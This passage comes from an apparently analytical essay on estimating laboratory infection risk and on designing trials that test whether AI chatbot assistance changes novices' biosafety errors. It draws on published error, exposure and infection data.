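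Now suppose that the true error rate could be twice or half as high as the estimate, the chance of exposure four times higher or lower, and the chance of infection ten times higher or lower. With every term at its lowest, the answer is about 0.001 infections. With every term at its highest, it is 8. The terms are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction all at once, so a fairer range combines them on a logarithmic scale. If the three uncertainties are independent, the result could be too high or too low by a factor of

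exp(√((ln 2)² + (ln 4)² + (ln 10)²)) ≈ 16

This gives a range of about 0.006 to 1.6 expected infections. Even a trial that measured the error rate perfectly would only reduce the factor from 16 to 15, because most of the uncertainty comes from the last two terms.

The comparison between the arms is much more reliable. If an error is equally likely to lead to an infection in both arms, the last two terms cancel. The arm with 25% more errors per person would then have 25% more infections, whether the expected number is 0.006 or 1.6.

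Gryphon Scientific, an American consultancy, faced the same problem when it assessed "gain-of-function" research, which can make viruses such as influenza more dangerous. Casagrande (2016) explains in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* that the study estimated how much the risk changed when researchers worked with modified viruses instead of ordinary ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had also wanted a figure for the absolute risk. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) write in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that the firm could give only a relative figure because it lacked data.

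### How often people make errors

Much of the missing data concerned human error. Gryphon judged human error to be the largest part of the risk, partly because most routes to an infection begin with somebody's mistake. People also fail more often than machines. In one of the firm's scenarios, a worker was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the fan was to fail.

Ritterson and Casagrande found only one source of error rates measured in biological workplaces, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians. Some earlier risk assessments had left out human error, and another had used the same failure rate for every kind of mistake. Gryphon borrowed its rates mainly from aerospace and nuclear power, which have studied human error for decades. A pilot who misreads a dial and a student who drops a tube may have similar lapses of attention, but nobody had checked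 whether such lapses are equally common in cockpits and laboratories.

Casagrande later helped to collect some of the missing data. Kim, Wyneken and colleagues (2024), in *Rate of Errors During Routine Biological Manipulations*, used GloGerm, a harmless tracer that glows under ultraviolet light, to find spills. In clinical laboratories in Brazil, Jordan and Tunisia, they added dummy samples to the routine work and checked surfaces at the end of the shift. At two American universities, volunteers repeatedly pipetted the tracer into plates with 96 small wells, and the researchers checked the work area after each plate.

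The median volunteer with significant laboratory experience made about 4 errors per 1,000 manipulations, and the median volunteer with little experience made about 8. If filling one well counts as one manipulation, an experienced person would spill something on about a third of plates and an inexperienced person on just over half. These rates are a good starting point for planning a trial, but they cover only spills, so opening a flask on the bench without spilling anything would not count as an error.

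Klotz (2019) disputes that the data were missing, arguing in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* that the incident reports American laboratories must file are enough to quantify human error at biosafety level 3, the level above BSL-2. Of the 749 reports to the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, he attributes 594 (79.3%) to human error. Of the 128 reports to the NIH, he attributes 86 (67.2%) to human error.

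These figures support Gryphon's view that people cause most accidents. But they are shares of reported incidents, and they can't supply the second term in the chain without a count of the acts that went well. Klotz's estimates of how likely a laboratory is to release a virus also depend heavily on the source. The NIH reports give a probability five to ten times higher than the Select Agent reports do. (Klotz wants tighter restrictions on research with bird flu strains that can spread through the air between mammals, and a high estimate supports his case.)

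### How often exposures cause infections

Canada has unusually good records of what happens after a laboratory exposure, because licensed laboratories must report every exposure involving an agent in Risk Group 2 or above. Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026), in *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, analysed reports on 1,058 exposed people from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 36 (3.4%) had a confirmed or suspected infection or developed antibodies that pointed to one, and the share varied greatly by route of exposure.

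| Route | People exposed | People infected | Share infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhalation | 663 | 6 | 0.9% |
| Needle or other sharp object | 133 | 6 | 4.5% |
| Skin contact | 45 | 2 | 4.4% |
| Contact with a mucous membrane | 27 | 1 | 3.7% |
| Swallowing | 12 | 7 | 58.3% |
| Unknown | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| All routes, including bites and others | 1,058 | 36 | 3.4% |

The records probably overstate how often swallowing a pathogen in a laboratory makes people ill. People rarely notice that they have swallowed a trace of bacteria, so these exposures are probably recorded mainly when somebody falls ill. The figure for inhalation may be low because, when a worker opens a dangerous culture on a bench, the laboratory reports everyone nearby as exposed, including people who breathed in nothing harmful.

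The overall figure of 3.4% could be too high or too low. If laboratories reported every infection but only a tenth of exposures, the true figure would be 0.34%. But 29% of the exposed people received preventive treatment within a week, and without it more of them might have become infected.

In the United States, the CDC received 639 reports of releases from 2004 to 2010, and 11 of them (1.7%) involved an infection, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. In Canada, 25 of 361 exposure incidents from 2016 to 2022 (6.9%) involved a confirmed or suspected infection, according to *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024). The Canadian rate is about four times the American rate, but the difference may only reflect which agents and events each system covers.

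A trial's organisers also need to use "exposure" in the same sense at every step of the estimate. An ultraviolet lamp can reveal a smear on a wrist that no laboratory would report. If the organisers multiplied 50 such smears by the Canadian rate of 3.4%, they would predict 1.7 infections from a hazardous agent. That is probably much too high, because the Canadian rate comes from exposures that somebody thought serious enough to report.

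### What the records leave out

No country's records show how many infections laboratories cause. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) searched journals and media reports and found 309 infected people and eight deaths in 94 reports. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* reports that 69.3% of these events were associated with procedural errors. A newer review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues), covers 2000 to 2024 and includes 712 human infections. That is more than double the earlier total for a period only three years longer, so much of the increase probably comes from which reports the reviewers found and counted.

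Such reviews can show that a kind of accident happens but not how often, because they depend on published accounts. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents.

Even where reporting is compulsory, a change in reported incidents is hard to interpret. Canada's rate of exposure incidents doubled between 2017 and 2018, from 4.6 to 9.4 per 100 licences. Balbontin and colleagues can't tell whether accidents became more common or laboratories became more willing to report them. Citations of human factors as a cause also rose from 13 to 53 that year. In March 2018, the agency added examples of human factors to the reporting form, which may have helped people recognise their own part in an incident.

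Inspectors in Canada compare laboratories' internal logs with the reports the government received. This can expose a laboratory that logs a spill without reporting it, but it can't detect a spill that a worker never mentions. *A Laboratory Critical Incident and Error Reporting System for Experimental Biomedicine* warns that people may cover up errors because they fear the consequences. Many people also don't know when they have made an error. In the study by Kim and colleagues, volunteers said when they thought they had made an error, and they identified at most 52% of their mistakes. Even a laboratory whose workers reported every error they noticed would therefore miss about half of its small spills. This is a strong argument for using tracers in a trial, because a reporting system can't capture errors that nobody noticed.

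### Do fewer near misses mean fewer serious accidents?

A trial will mostly record minor errors, which help predict serious accidents only if the two rise and fall together. Ritterson and Casagrande argue that serious incidents are often the rare result of a series of common mistakes. If they are right, a trial arm with fewer common mistakes should also have fewer serious accidents.

Ritterson and Casagrande's main example comes from aviation. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people. Weeks earlier, a flight on another airline had narrowly escaped an accident with the same cause, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The US aviation regulator then set up a no-fault system for reporting mistakes, however small, and by 2017 the accident rate was about a third of its level in the early 1970s. Ritterson and Casagrande present the link as a correlation, and aircraft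 and navigation also improved over those decades. American laboratories still lack an equivalent reporting system for work with the most dangerous agents, according to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*.

The aviation example supports learning from near misses, but it does not show that a lower count means more safety. After a no-fault reporting system opens, reports may rise because people have become more honest, even as flying becomes safer. Counting errors from video avoids this problem.

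Canadian reports provide some more direct support. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, found that common factors in that year's 71 exposure incidents included working with cultures outside the safety cabinet and wearing too little face protection, lapses that observers in a trial would also count.

Minor and severe events can have different causes. In the Canadian data for 2016 to 2024, inhalation accounted for 64% of exposures that caused no infection but only 17% of those that caused one. People who became infected were also twice as likely to have been doing research on live animals. A model that reduced the errors behind most exposures might therefore have little effect on those behind most infections.

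AI assistance could make infections more likely while reducing the total number of errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that touching a phone with a used glove has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an infection, and that spinning an unsealed tube has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If AI assistance prevented 50 of the glove errors but led to one more unsealed tube being spun, there would be 49 fewer errors but a higher risk of infection.

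| | Phone touches | Unsealed tubes | Total errors | Expected infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a model | 200 | 2 | 202 | 0.004 |
| With a model | 100 | 6 | 106 | 0.007 |

The model nearly halves the number of errors but raises the expected number of infections by 75%, because the average error is more dangerous with the model than without it. The last two terms of the chain therefore no longer cancel.

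The Canadian differences may partly reflect which exposures people noticed. The route was unknown for 31% of the infected people, compared with 10% of the others. Infected people were about half as likely to see occupational health staff within a week, and nearly three times as likely to seek medical help later than that. This pattern would make sense if many of them didn't know about the exposure until they felt ill. Klotz describes 11 laboratory infections in the NIH reports, and for eight of them neither the worker nor the laboratory knew the cause. Some of these infections may have started with the kind of small, unnoticed error that a tracer would reveal. Nobody can confirm this from the reports, and an unknown cause could equally be an unusual one.

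The reply justifies counting minor errors, but not adding them all together. If people in one arm open fewer flasks on the bench, they will probably have fewer accidents caused by open flasks, but we can't infer anything about needle injuries. Organisers should therefore publish the count for each type of error, so that a biosafety officer can give more weight to the types that matter most for a particular agent.

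### From harmless cells to dangerous agents

If harmless cells make people less careful, a trial that uses them would overstate the error rate for hazardous work. Kim and colleagues found little sign of this. The clinical staff, who treated the dummy samples as real, had error rates comparable to those of volunteers who knew their liquid was harmless. The researchers conclude that volunteer studies can reproduce real laboratory conditions.

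This is the best evidence available, but the two groups worked in different countries and did different tasks, so another difference between them could have hidden a real effect of fear. A better test would have the same people do the same task with samples they believed were real and with samples they knew were dummies.

The finding also concerns spills, which are mostly slips of the hand. Gryphon called these skill-based errors and distinguished them from rule-based errors, in which someone departs from a procedure by accident or on purpose, and knowledge-based errors, which come from ignorance or poor judgment. Klotz claims that human error is mostly independent of the pathogen and the biosafety level. That seems more plausible for dropped tubes than for skipped precautions, because fear of the pathogen probably does little to prevent slips but may well lead someone to put on goggles.

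The chance of infection always has to come from research on the specific agent, because the same droplet might carry enough of one virus to infect someone but not enough of another. Release measurements from staged spills help with the earlier step of estimating where droplets go, which depends much more on the liquid and the accident than on the microbe.

### From a supervised trial to unsupervised work

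A person working alone would probably make more errors than the same person in a trial, where everyone has safety training and a safety officer is nearby. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that techniques such as pipetting and sterile work take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. They base this on their own laboratory experience and give no error data. If they are right, an unsupervised beginner stays clumsy for longer.

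They also point out that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of user error, and they are concerned that inexperience may therefore not stop an attacker. The same tolerance also raises the risk of accidents, because it gives a careless person little reason to improve.

The later terms in the chain would rise too. Someone without a working safety cabinet is more likely to breathe in what a spill releases. Ritterson and Casagrande argue that after an exposure, a worker who notifies the right people and follows isolation rules is much less likely to infect others, but a person working in a garage may have nobody to notify. A trial's error rate is therefore best read as an underestimate for unsupervised work, and its exposure rate as a larger underestimate.

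Official records are of little help in studying people who do biology outside institutions. Canada's reporting system has a category for them, but only licence holders have to report, and work with Risk Group 1 organisms needs no licence.

### From mid-2025 models to current ones

Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, according to the METR post, and the models its participants used are now more than a year old. Any effect AI had on safety errors during the trial could be larger, smaller or reversed today. The post says it is unclear whether such trials over- or underestimate AI's real-world effects, and suggests running them about twice a year.

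The error rate in the internet arm and the share of errors that leave tracer on skin don't depend on which chatbot the other arm used, so they would stay useful longer than results that do. Later trials could use both for planning, but they would still need their own internet arm because the participants and websites would be different.

Between trials, researchers could give a new model the questions participants asked in an earlier trial and count how many answers include the right precaution. If the share rose from 40% to 90%, answers that omit precautions would probably cause fewer errors. But this test would not measure whether people trust the new model more and check its answers less, or whether they change what they attempt. A better model might lead beginners to try riskier work.

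### Comparing novices with trained staff

Suppose novices make 8 errors per 1,000 acts in the internet arm and 7 in the LLM arm. Readers can't tell from this whether 7 is alarming or ordinary. If trained laboratory staff did the same tasks in the same rooms, were scored on the same sheet, and made 4 errors per 1,000 acts, readers could see that the LLM had closed a quarter of the gap between novices and trained staff.

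Including trained staff in the trial would also help link its error rates to infection records, which mostly describe trained workers. If an agent infects 1 in 1,000 trained workers a year, and novices make twice as many errors per act as staff, then the estimate for novices doing the same amount of the same work is about 2 infections per 1,000 a year. This estimate doesn't require knowing how often errors lead to exposures or exposures to infections, but it assumes that an error is equally dangerous in both groups. The true figure could be higher if novices deal with spills less well.

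The group needn't be large. If novices really make twice as many errors as staff, and people within each group vary moderately (a φ of 0.4 in the negative binomial model), each of 20 staff and 76 novices would need to fill only four or five 96-well plates to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Organisers can't randomly assign people to have ten years of experience, so the comparison with staff is weaker evidence of cause than the comparison between the arms. Staff may be older, more cautious or the kind of people who stay in laboratory work. They also work faster. A staff member who makes 4 errors per 1,000 transfers at 200 transfers an hour makes as many errors per hour as a beginner who makes 8 per 1,000 at 100 an hour. Organisers should therefore compare the groups' errors per act or per finished culture rather than per hour.

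Trained staff are a benchmark for normal practice, which can be poor. The BSL-2 workers in the earlier observation study seldom washed their hands when leaving the laboratory, so a beginner could do as well as they did and still carry material out.
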